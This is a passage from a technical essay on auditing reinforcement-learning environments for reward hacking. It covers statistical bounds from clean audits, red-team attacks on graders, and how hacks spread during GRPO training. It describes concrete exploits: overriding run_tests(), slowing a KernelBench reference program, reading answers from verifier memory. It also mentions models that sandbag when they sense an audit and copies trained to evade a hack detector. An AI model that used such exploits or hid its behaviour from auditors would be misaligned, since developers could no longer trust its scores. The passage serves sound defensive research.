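The beta-binomial bound is lower, but it depends on the shape of the Beta distribution as well as on ρ. Suppose the policy hacks in half of the episodes in a few exploitable environments and never in the rest. Then ρ is again about 0.5, but the audit would find a hack in nearly every exploitable environment it included, with an average of about 7.5 hacks in each. The bound would be 0.75%, much closer to the design-effect figure. When no hacks are observed, the team can't tell which shape is right. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial bound in published reports, but a team that can't justify its choice of shape would do better to publish the design-effect bound of 0.8%.

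### Where ρ can come from

We can't estimate ρ from a record with no observed hacks. The standard estimator compares the variation between environments with the variation within them, and both are zero, so it gives 0/0. The clustered standard error in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) doesn't help either. It sums products of deviations from the average, which are all zero, so the standard error is zero whatever the value of ρ.

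Software may hide the problem by returning ρ = 0. Bay and Yearick warn that the estimator can be small or negative when many problems are never solved, and they advise rounding negative values up to zero. That is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark, but in a clean audit the estimator is 0/0. If a program reported this as zero, the 0.1% bound would depend on an untested assumption.

The evidence has to come from audits that did find hacks. Suppose an earlier audit with the same design found 24 hacks, with 12 in one environment, 9 in another and 3 in a third. Each of the 12 hacks had 11 others among the remaining 14 episodes in its environment, each of the 9 had 8, and each of the 3 had 2. The average share is

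(12 × 11 + 9 × 8 + 3 × 2)/(24 × 14) = 0.625

so ρ is roughly 0.6. This is a very uncertain estimate, because it rests on only three environments with hacks. For a related calculation, clustered standard errors, *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. It will also tend to be too high, as estimates of r from known exploits are, but here that error is on the safe side, since a higher ρ raises the bound.

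Correlations in ordinary task success are a poor substitute for correlations in hacking. Bay and Yearick found values from 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on two sets of maths problems. Hacks may cluster at least as strongly. Roth and colleagues saw hack rates vary widely between environments with the same type of planted flaw, but this doesn't justify using the maths figures for hacks.

Pooling data from different sources can also inflate ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) computes the design effect separately for correct and incorrect answers, because an accurate language-model judge accepts nearly all correct answers and few incorrect ones. If the two were pooled, that difference would look like correlation. *Who Gets Named* got a design effect of 5.35 for one comparison when it pooled two groups of prompts and 3.83 when it kept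 them separate. An auditor who pools a carefully built set of environments with a sloppy one would overstate ρ in the same way.

When groups are large, even a tiny ρ matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, and the median design effect was 1.9. The highest correlation, 0.036, gave a design effect of 31.5. If ten verifier templates graded 300 audit episodes each, a ρ of 0.036 within templates would give a design effect of 11.8 and an upper bound of 1.2% on the exploit rate. An estimate of ρ from only ten templates, or 14 subjects, is itself unreliable.

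Published results rarely include the counts needed to estimate ρ. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 test prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It mentions only that about half of the responses to one prompt were harmful. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt, but not the rate per response or ρ. If auditors who find hacks reported the number in each environment, auditors who later find none could use those counts to estimate ρ.

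Without usable data, the team can assume the worst and set ρ to 1, which amounts to counting groups instead of episodes.

| Episodes grouped by | Groups | Upper bound if all episodes in a group have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, with five seeds in each environment | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Environment | 200 | 1.5% |
| Verifier template, with ten in use | 10 | 26% |
| Message channel open to every agent | 1 | 95% |

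A bound of 1.5% may still be useful, but 26% is too high to be. More episodes wouldn't lower the 26% bound, so the team would have to inspect the ten templates directly. The remedy for the message channel is to close it and run the audit again.

### Conservative inference when tests may be correlated

An auditor may be fairly sure, but not certain, that the episodes are independent. Conservative Bayesian inference can account for that doubt by reporting the lowest confidence consistent with a few prior beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to do this for safety-critical software.

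They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous test failed. In the audit's terms, p is the overall hack rate and λ is the chance that a hack follows a hack. For the overall rate to stay at p, the chance that a hack follows a clean episode must be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). If λ equals p, the episodes are independent. If λ is higher, one hack makes another more likely and hacks come in runs. If λ is lower, one hack makes another less likely. The chance of n clean episodes is

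(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

At a hack rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean episodes rises from 5% to 22% if λ is 0.5, and to 74% if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, every episode has the same outcome as the first, and the chance is 99.9% for an audit of any length.

Salako and Zhao's first example is a safety system that acts only on demand. Before testing, an assessor is 75% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and she wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If she assumes the tests are independent, each test without a failure raises her confidence towards 100%. But if she gives any probability at all to positive correlation between tests, her guaranteed confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as the tests without failures continue.

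In the second example, a nuclear reactor's protection system is simple enough that it might contain no faults, and the assessor is 70% confident that it doesn't. Her confidence in the one-in-10,000 bound now keeps rising but levels off below 100%. With θ for her prior confidence that there are no faults, φ for the prior probability of positive correlation and b for the bound, the limit is

θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ)

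If φ were 5%, the limit would be 93%.

The same calculation works for the audit of 200 environments. As in the earlier example with independent episodes, suppose the auditor is initially 50% confident that the hack rate is at most 0.01% and wants to claim that it is at most 0.1%. The third column of the table adds a 5% prior probability of positive correlation. The last column keeps that 5% but assumes she is initially 50% confident that the hack rate is exactly zero.

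| Clean episodes | Confidence if episodes are independent | With 5% doubt, rate at most 0.01% | With 5% doubt, rate possibly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 79% | 91% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | 33% | 91% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.05% | 91% |

The confidence in the third column peaks at about 85%, after roughly 4,400 episodes, and then falls because a very long clean record is unlikely even at a low hack rate if episodes are independent. If the rate is 0.01% and episodes are independent, the chance of 100,000 clean episodes is about 1 in 22,000. If the rate is just above 0.1% but all episodes share one outcome, the chance is 99.9%. The second explanation therefore becomes far more probable than the first, even though its prior probability was only 5%. If the rate is exactly zero, a clean record is certain. More episodes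 can't separate this explanation from the shared-outcome one, because they don't change the chance of a clean record under either.

Salako and Zhao suggest some ways unreliable software could pass every test. The tests may be unusually easy, the procedure that generates them may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the checker may miss the failures. An audit could go wrong in a similar way if, for example, its detector stopped reading the logs and returned "no hack" every time.

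Even slight doubt about independence can raise the bound enormously. In one calculation, 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99% upper bound of 0.0047% on the failure rate if the tests are independent. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 10%. Belief in negative correlation makes almost no difference, because a long run without failures is evidence against it.

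This fall in confidence is less paradoxical than it looks, because it describes the worst case among all priors that fit the auditor's statements. The worst prior puts the whole 5% on λ = 1 and on a rate just above the bound, and puts the favourable 50% at exactly 0.01%. Few auditors believe exactly that, and one with a more moderate prior could gain confidence from every clean episode. Being more specific about the rate alone doesn't prevent the fall, though. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give the assessor a complete continuous prior for the failure rate and leave only the dependence open, and her guaranteed confidence still eventually falls to zero.

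In the Klotz model, which is also a simplification, each outcome depends directly only on the one before it, and the strength of that dependence never changes. This suits a series of episodes with shared memory better than it suits 200 environments run in parallel, for which the beta-binomial model is more natural.

An assessor can eventually become more confident after a few isolated failures than after none. If λ were 1, every episode after a failure would also fail, so a success after a failure rules that value out. Further successes then count in the system's favour again, but the assessor needs many more of them to make up for the failure.

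An auditor can get similar evidence without waiting for a real hack. She can plant known hacks among the episodes to check that the detector keeps working, clear the memory between episodes and prevent the agents from communicating. If these steps let her rule out any λ above 0.5 while the 5% doubt remains, her guaranteed confidence is 92% instead of 84% after 3,000 clean episodes, and 99.8% instead of 79% after 10,000.

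## When the probing policy is too weak to find the exploit

The 0.1% bound applies only to the policy that produced the 3,000 episodes. Even if the episodes are independent and the detector misses nothing, a more capable policy could hack far more often in the same environments.

Let p be the probing policy's hack rate and k × p the hack rate of a stronger policy. A clean audit puts an upper bound on p but not on k, because none of its episodes came from the stronger policy. Suppose every environment has a two-step exploit, and the probing policy can almost never do the second step. Three million clean episodes would lower the bound on p to 0.0001%, but the stronger policy could still hack in every episode, which would make k at least a million.

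*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, calls a developer's capability evaluation a lower bound. An audit likewise gives a lower bound on how exploitable the environments are, because a stronger policy may find exploits that the probing policy missed.

### Two attackers on the same 49 tasks

Rajan had two models attack the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model saw the bug report, the tests that a correct patch must pass, and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix, which the prompt labelled as the answer not to give. Each model could propose up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran only the patches that the model rated at least 7 out of 10 for confidence.

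A patch that passes the tests may be correct, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the project's fix. Patches with the same changed lines, apart from trivial differences, didn't count as exploits. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran each script twice on the project's fix, dropped any input that gave different results the two times, and then ran the script on the attacker's patches. A patch counted as an exploit if it gave a different result from the fix on any remaining input.

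| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one run | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the project's fix, three runs | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

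The newer model more than doubled the share of tasks with a known exploit, although the tasks and tests were the same. Over its three runs with the fix, it found exploits in 35 of the 49 tasks (71%).

The last row is closer to what a policy could find in training, where it wouldn't see the fix. Without the fix, Sonnet 5.5 passed fewer tasks and often wrote the correct patch by accident. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the project's fix, compared with 6 of 141 when the prompt showed it the fix to avoid. An audit that treated every passing patch as a hack would have included these correct patches. It would also have put Sonnet 4's rate at 28.6% by counting three of its 14 tasks on which the only passing patches were the real fix.

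The exact percentages are uncertain. The 49 tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 repositories, and models from one family wrote both the attacks and the checking scripts. A script can miss a difference, and a patch that behaves differently from the project's fix may still be a valid solution. A person read the Sonnet 4 patches but none of the 179 Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the fix. Under the stricter standard in the last column, Sonnet 5.5's rate is still more than twice Sonnet 4's. Rajan concludes that such a rate is a property of the tests and the attacker together, and that auditors should name the attacker and repeat the runs.

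### No hacks in 61 science tasks

Rajan also ran an attacker that found nothing on tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that grades scientific outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. The attacker was Sonnet 5.5 working as a coding agent, with one attempt of up to an hour per task. Rajan told it to work out how the grader behaved, build a stand-in for the grader and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It scored 0 on all 61 tasks it finished.

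The usual formula gives an upper bound of 4.8% on this agent's success rate. Because the agent was told to cheat, its zero successes are better evidence than zero successes from a policy that was just doing the tasks.

Rajan then tested 40 of the graders without an attacker. He made 780 wrong versions of the reference solution's outputs by scaling, adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values, and submitted them to the graders. Five of the 40 graders (12.5%) were too loose. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optima were missing. The red-team agent had finished four of these five tasks and scored 0 on each.

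The two results are compatible, because 4.8% is an upper bound on how often one agent succeeds and 12.5% is the share of graders that accept wrong outputs. The agent's failure on the four tasks also doesn't show that it couldn't exploit them, since four failures only give an upper bound of 53% on its success rate.

The five loose graders may also matter less than the 12.5% suggests. Each altered output started from a correct answer, which a policy trying to avoid the work wouldn't have. A policy could still skip finding the optima if it knew the minimum values. But for a grader that accepts a map scaled by 1.34, Rajan says a domain expert would have to decide how much error is acceptable. The altered outputs are best treated as a check on the grader that doesn't depend on anyone's skill at attacking it. They are easy to generate and require no language model, so an auditor who has observed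 no hacks could run the same test on her environments wherever the verifier scores an output.

### No reason to hack

The probing policy may be able to use an exploit but have no reason to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the only two models that never hacked on Thaman's standard tasks, and neither was told to cheat. Thaman then made the tasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest run rose from 12 to 23. On the harder tasks, Sonnet hacked in 1.8% of runs and Opus in 1.2%. Sonnet's rate is above the 1.3% upper bound from its clean runs on the standard tasks. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models tested.

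An auditor can check for this by counting how often the policy earned the reward honestly. Suppose the probing policy solved 2,700 of 3,000 episodes honestly. Only the other 300 show what it does when honest work fails, and the upper bound on its hack rate in those episodes is 1.0%. This count is only a rough guide, because some policies hack even when they could do the work. In Thaman's tests, o3 completed 87.9% of tasks and hacked in 11.8% of runs.

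The simplest remedy is to tell the policy to earn the reward without doing the task. To learn what the policy does without that instruction, the auditor can instead make the task harder or impossible to solve honestly. ImpossibleBench, which Thaman compares with his own benchmark, uses tasks with no honest solution, so every pass must be a hack.

### Too few tries

A policy often misses an exploit in one attempt and finds it in another. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, GPT-5.6 Sol was told to cheat on 102 command-line tasks. It succeeded in 43.5% of its attempts, but it cheated successfully on 68.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Similarly, each of Sonnet 5.5's runs on Rajan's tasks failed to exploit six or seven tasks that the same model exploited in another run.

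An audit that finds no exploits can't show whether more attempts would have found one. To check, the auditor can run the policy repeatedly in similar environments with known exploits and count how many environments it has exploited so far after each round. If the count is still rising in the last round, the audit probably needs more rounds too. The auditor should also look for episodes that hit the time limit, or in which the policy planned an attack but lacked the tool to carry it out.

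Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave their attacker summaries of its failed attempts so that it wouldn't repeat them. This should find more exploits than the same number of fresh starts, but the attempts are not independent, so they shouldn't count as separate episodes in the upper-bound formula.

### Missing knowledge of the verifier

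More tries help little if the policy doesn't know what to attack. Zhong and colleagues describe a task from KernelBench, a benchmark in which a model writes code for a graphics processor and earns more reward the faster that code runs relative to a reference program. An attacker that could read the verifier's code slowed the reference program down by finding it in memory and making it do useless work before each measurement, which gave a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers with the verifier's code succeeded with this trick twice, while none succeeded with it in 49 attempts without the code.

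*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* measures the effect of this knowledge on a larger scale. Three models attacked tasks whose verifiers had already been moved into a separate sandbox. They made three attempts per task in each of three conditions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | No extra information | List of known exploits | Verifier's code |
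|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 0.6% | 74.2% |
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.9% | 3.9% | 89.9% |
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.9% | 3.3% | 78.4% |

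Without the verifier's code, Sol found no exploits in 159 attempts on KernelBench, which gives an upper bound of 1.9% on its exploit rate. With the code, it succeeded in 154 of 159 attempts. The bound was correct for Sol without the code, but all 53 tasks were exploitable.

The list of known exploits made all three models less successful on Terminal Bench. Many of the listed attacks required tampering with the machine that ran the tests, which the sandbox now prevented, so the list may have led the models to try exploits that no longer worked. An auditor who gives the policy hints should also run it without them.

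She can test for missing knowledge by giving the policy the verifier's code in a sample of environments. If it starts hacking there, it didn't hack earlier partly because it lacked that knowledge. The hack rate with the code is a poor forecast of the rate in training, where the policy won't see the code, but exploits found this way can still matter to policies that never see it. The same study used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to find exploits and repair the Terminal Bench verifiers. Opus 5, which couldn't see the code, later exploited the repaired verifiers in 12.1% of attempts when Luna had been able to read the code, compared with 25.8% when Luna had not.

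Zhong and colleagues show that an uninformed attacker's failure can be misleading. Their procedure alternates attacks and repairs, and it declares a verifier robust against the current attacker after three failed attempts in a row. When Gemini 3 Flash attacked a matrix-multiplication task without seeing the code, the procedure stopped after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attempts, the same rate as before the repairs. When Flash could read the code, the procedure stopped after eight rounds, and Opus then failed in all 49 attempts. The procedure had declared both verifiers robust against Flash, but three failures are very little evidence even about Flash, since they give an upper bound of 63% on its success rate.

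Informed attacks can be cheap. The full search and repair with Luna cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in model fees, excluding some judging and review. At that price, running it on the audit's 200 environments would cost about $290.

### Refusal and awareness of being tested

A model told to cheat may refuse. Refusals are usually easy to find in the logs, but an automated hack counter will record them as clean episodes. If the policy refused in 1,200 of the 3,000 episodes, only 1,800 tested whether it could hack, and the bound on its success rate when it tries is 0.17% instead of 0.10%. The auditor can explain in the prompt that she owns the environments and wants to repair them, or use a model that refuses less. If the policy to be trained will see the same prompt, the episodes with refusals do belong in the estimate of its hack rate.

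Restrictions in the prompt can also keep a probing policy from finding an exploit. Rajan's red-team agent had instructions not to read the tests or tamper with the grading, so its count of zero exploits doesn't cover attacks that would have broken those rules.

A policy may also behave well because it has recognized that it is being audited. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that models can deliberately underperform on capability tests. The auditor can search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. Thaman found an explicit rationale in only 72% of the hacks by models that exposed their reasoning, and a model could likewise hold back without writing down why.

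A better test is to plant the same exploits in two versions of an environment, one that looks like an audit and one that looks like ordinary training. A policy that uses the exploits only in the second version is probably reacting to signs that it is being tested. The remedy is to run the audit through the training system, with the same prompts, file names and logging.

If changing the prompt isn't enough, the team can train a disposable copy of the policy to hack. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, rewarding the copy for scoring highly and evading a detector, and penalizing it for drifting too far from normal text. In their coding experiments, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gamed the tests about 4% of the time before reinforcement learning and 55% to 61% afterwards, even with ordinary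 training that didn't reward evasion. Training can overcome reluctance as well as lack of skill, but only if the copy occasionally succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

### Measuring the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort to get a policy to show what it can do, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test got out of a model and what a better test would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which changing the elicitation affected results on some agentic tasks much more than changing the model version did. On Rajan's tasks the two effects were closer in size. Showing Sonnet 5.5 the project's fix added 26 percentage points, and replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 added 35.

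A team could measure how many exploits its probing policy misses by running it on environments with known exploits. Of the 49 tasks, for example, at least 35 were exploitable, and Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11, which is at most 31% (11/35) of the exploitable ones. Suppose a policy with that success rate finds nothing in 200 environments sampled at random from a larger collection. The earlier upper bound on the exploitable fraction of the collection was 1.49% divided by the chance of a hack in an exploitable environment. If that chance is 11/35, the bound is about 4.7%.

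This correction has the same weakness as the one for detector sensitivity, since it holds only if the unknown exploits are about as hard to find as the known ones. A team can't take a standard multiplier from published work either, because the reported multipliers vary widely. Sonnet 5.5's rate was 2.6 times Sonnet 4's, while on KernelBench the verifier's code raised Sol's success rate at least 50-fold.

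### A probe that matches the policy to be trained

An audit arguably shouldn't be faulted for missing exploits that only a stronger policy could find if no stronger policy will be trained in the environments. Zhong and colleagues make this argument for attackers and trained policies of the same model generation. Such models learned from similar data and have similar abilities, so an attacker is unlikely to miss an exploit that the trained policy would find.

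The argument is strongest when the probing policy is the checkpoint from which training will start, with the same prompt, tools, memory and time limits. The 0.1% bound then applies directly to the first training steps, and the ratio k is 1. A team that wants to know only this rate should run the policy exactly as training will and leave out the instruction to cheat, because that instruction would change the policy.

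Similar models don't find all the same exploits, and even a single model varies between runs. In each run, Sonnet 5.5 missed several exploitable tasks that it found in another run with the same prompt and weights. A training run makes far more attempts than an audit, so it is more likely to reach the exploits that a single audit pass misses. The policy can also learn exploits as it trains.

The argument also fails when a team tests environments with one model and later uses them with a stronger one. Suppose a team had used Sonnet 4 to audit Rajan's 49 tasks, deleted the 11 it could exploit and kept the other 38. Sonnet 4 would have no observed exploits on the remaining tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 could exploit at least 24 of them (63%). The team would have to repeat the audit with each new model. A vendor has the same problem from the start, because its customers may train stronger models than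 the one it used for the audit.

If no stronger model is available, giving the weaker model more information can partly compensate. On Terminal Bench, moving the verifiers into a sandbox reduced Sol's success rate without the verifiers' code from 43.5% to 19.9%, and Luna's informed search and repairs reduced it further to 7.8%. Sol still succeeded in 49.3% of attempts when it could read the repaired verifiers.

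## From a clean audit to a training run

A clean audit puts an upper bound on the hack rate, but even a low rate can produce many hacks over a long training run. If the owner of the 200 environments plans a run of one million episodes, a hack rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 hacks. This estimate assumes the policy keeps behaving as it did in the audit, but reinforcement learning is meant to change the policy.

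### The size of the run

A clean audit of n episodes bounds the hack rate at about 3/n. If the rate stays constant, a run of N episodes contains at most about 3N/n hacks on average. To bring this bound below one, the audit needs more than three times as many clean episodes as the run has.

| Claim about a run of one million episodes | Clean audit episodes needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1,000 hacks expected | 3,000 |
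| At most one hack expected | 3 million |
| At most a 5% chance of any hack | 58 million |

The last row is much larger because a run with one expected hack still has a 63% chance of containing at least one. An imperfect detector raises all three figures. At a sensitivity of 60%, the second row becomes 5 million. The figures are worst cases, since under the predictive formula a run as long as the audit has a 50% chance of being clean.

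By the same arithmetic, after 3,000 clean episodes, the upper bound on the expected number of hacks reaches one in a training run of only 1,000 episodes. A run that long is about four training steps in the small experiments described below, which use 256 episodes per step, and 4% of one step at Xiaomi's scale.

Few teams would run an audit three times as long as the training. They might not need to if the policy never changed, since 1,000 hacks would be only a thousandth of the run. But training can reinforce those hacks and make them more frequent.

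### How one rewarded hack becomes many

GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for its group, measured in standard deviations. In a group of 16 where one attempt hacks successfully and the other 15 fail, the hack scores +3.9 and each failure scores −0.26. If seven honest attempts also pass, the hack scores only +1, the same as they do. If all 16 pass, every score is zero and the group provides no learning signal. A rare hack is therefore reinforced most strongly on tasks that the policy can't yet do honestly.

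How fast the hack spreads depends on the details, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. Assume that the policy has one kind of hack available, that the hack always earns full reward, that honest performance stays constant, and that each step has 256 episodes. The table compares two rules for how the odds of a hack grow. Under the first, every training step multiplies the odds by 1.1. Under the second, every hack that occurs multiplies them by 1.1, so they don't change until the first hack occurs.

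| Starting hack rate | Steps to reach 50%, growth per step | Steps to reach 50%, growth per hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 43 |
| 0.01% | 97 | 430 |
| 0.001% | 121 | 4,300 |

A run of 200 steps has 51,200 episodes. If the hack rate stayed at 0.1%, about 51 of them would be hacks, compared with about 32,500 if the rate started at 0.1% and followed the first rule.

How much a larger audit helps depends on the rule. Under the first rule, a clean audit ten times as large gives the team only 24 more steps before hacks take over. Under the second, it gives them ten times as many steps, which may be more than the whole run.

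*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by the company Prime Intellect on its own small experiments, provides some evidence on this. A one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden extra reward for using a particular word. The word "midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories before training and reached 50% after 18 steps. "Ocean" started at 0.47% and took 44 steps to reach 50%. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. So a word with a starting rate ten times lower needed more than five times as many steps to reach 50%, which falls between the two rules.

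The starting rates are rough estimates, though. The three lowest in the experiment match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%. Prime Intellect concludes that no pattern with a nonzero probability is rare enough to be safe, and that rarity only delays learning it. That seems right for a word that can turn up in any story, but less convincing for an exploit that needs several correct steps in a row, because a run can end before the policy ever completes the exploit.

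The same experiments support the point about hard tasks. In another set of them, the model wrote short texts under formatting rules and earned hidden reward for using the word "silver". When it had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" took over after 38 steps. When it got partial credit for seven rules and could improve gradually, "silver" took over after 77 steps. An audit could have found the same starting exploit rate in all these set-ups.

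### From 0.09% to 79%

In a more realistic case, a policy finds a flaw in its grader. In late 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Nothing in the prompt or in earlier fine-tuning encouraged the model to do this.

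Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its attempts. The researchers then ran GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. The model learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run they observed. After training, it hacked in 79% of attempts on held-out problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. A copy trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

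The starting rate of 0.09% is just below the bound from the audit of 200 environments. An audit of 3,000 independent episodes at that rate would find no hacks 6.7% of the time, so a clean record doesn't rule out a policy like this one. An audit of 500 episodes would have a 64% chance of finding no hacks.

But not every policy that starts near zero ends up hacking. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a few hacks, and all three began reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero. Two later hacked in most episodes, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. A clean audit before training would not have shown which of the three would end up hacking.

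In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the timing in 325 training runs on two small Qwen3 models, nearly all of them with the `run_tests()` loophole. They define onset as the first step in which at least half of the episodes are hacks. A policy with a higher starting rate sometimes reached onset later than one with a lower rate. Even with the same starting policy, onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

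More attempts per problem can make reward hacking start earlier. GRPO can reinforce a hack only if one appears in the group, and at a rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 contains a hack 1.6% of the time, while a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time. Starting with the easiest problems also led to early hacking. Four problem orderings designed with a simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orderings.

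The simulator learns from a few runs how rewarded hacks on one problem change behaviour on others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight training set-ups of the larger one, with an average error of 11%. Predictions from five real runs of the same set-up had an error of 24%.

This is impressive, but it doesn't help much after a clean audit, because the simulator needs reference runs in which the hack occurred. It also needs the starting hack rate on every problem, and measuring those rates took 1,024 attempts per problem, or about a million episodes in total. Where the measured rate is zero, the simulator substitutes a small positive number, so its forecast for an unobserved hack would depend on that substitute.

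### Four exploits with no early hacks

In 2026, EleutherAI, a research group, tracked how hacks emerge in a model that starts with almost none. The researchers generated about 1,200 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a verifier with one known flaw and a secure verifier without it, and a solution that passes only the flawed verifier is a hack. The prompt includes a hint that tells the model enough to use the flaw. The researchers kept only problems that another model, DeepSeek Chat V3, had failed to solve.

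They discarded two kinds of exploit and divided the rest into 14 for training and 10 for testing. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given solutions, to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of the training exploits, and saved checkpoints along the way. This was cheaper than reinforcement learning and gave a more predictable learning curve. The group had also tried reinforcement learning, but EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was harder than expected to get hacks to emerge that way, possibly because hacking doesn't readily generalize from one problem to another in Qwen 3 models.

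At the early checkpoints, the researchers sampled 64 solutions per test problem. For four of the test exploits, they saw no hacks at checkpoints 1, 6 and 15. Three of these exploits require the solution to read the expected answers from the verifier's memory while it runs, and the fourth lets the solution supply its own validator. At checkpoint 25, the hack rate for the four together was 0.1%. It then rose to 4% at checkpoint 44, 33% at checkpoint 76 and 44% at checkpoint 228.

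The four exploits covered 62 problems, so 64 attempts at each problem gave 3,968 episodes per checkpoint, somewhat more than in the audit of 200 environments. Each of the three clean records would have given an upper bound of about 0.08%. These bounds may all have been correct for their own checkpoints, but none indicated that the rate would later reach 44%.

The experiment overstates how reliably hacks would emerge in a training run. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model successful hacks from the first step, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy has to find one itself. The hints also make hacks easier to find. However, the model learned to use the four exploits without training on them.

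### Importance sampling

EleutherAI also tried to estimate the hack rate while it was too low to observe. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare behaviour more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. The researchers assumed that a reasoning model about to hack will usually write out thoughts about hacking before writing its solution, so they wrote the opening words of such reasoning and let the model continue.

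The openings came from a *donor*, a copy of GPT-OSS-20b that the researchers had fine-tuned on hacks with the reasoning left out. When the donor later produced reasoning, it still hacked in about 34% of cases, and the reasoning generally revealed its intention to hack. Because the fine-tuning hadn't trained the reasoning directly, the openings were still natural text for the original model.

Let q(y) be the probability that the donor writes opening y, and p(y) the probability that the model under study would write it unprompted. For m sampled openings, let Eᵢ be 1 if continuation i is a hack and 0 otherwise. The estimated hack rate for one problem is

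estimate = (1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The researchers average this over problems. The ratio p/q is the weight that corrects for the donor's enthusiasm.

For example, suppose the model writes a certain opening once in 100,000 attempts and then hacks half the time, so its hack rate by this route is 1 in 200,000. The donor writes the same opening in a tenth of its samples. Out of 1,000 samples, about 100 contain the opening, and about 50 of those end in a hack. Each hack has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.0001/1,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 200,000. An ordinary audit would have needed about 200,000 episodes to see one hack.

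The results were much worse than this.

| Checkpoint | All exploits: estimated rate | All exploits: measured rate | Four late exploits: estimated rate | Four late exploits: measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 0.00000000017% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 0.0074% | 0 |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 0.000009% | 0 |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 0.081% | 0.099% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.75% | 4.0% |
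| 76 | 140% | 35% | 43% | 33% |
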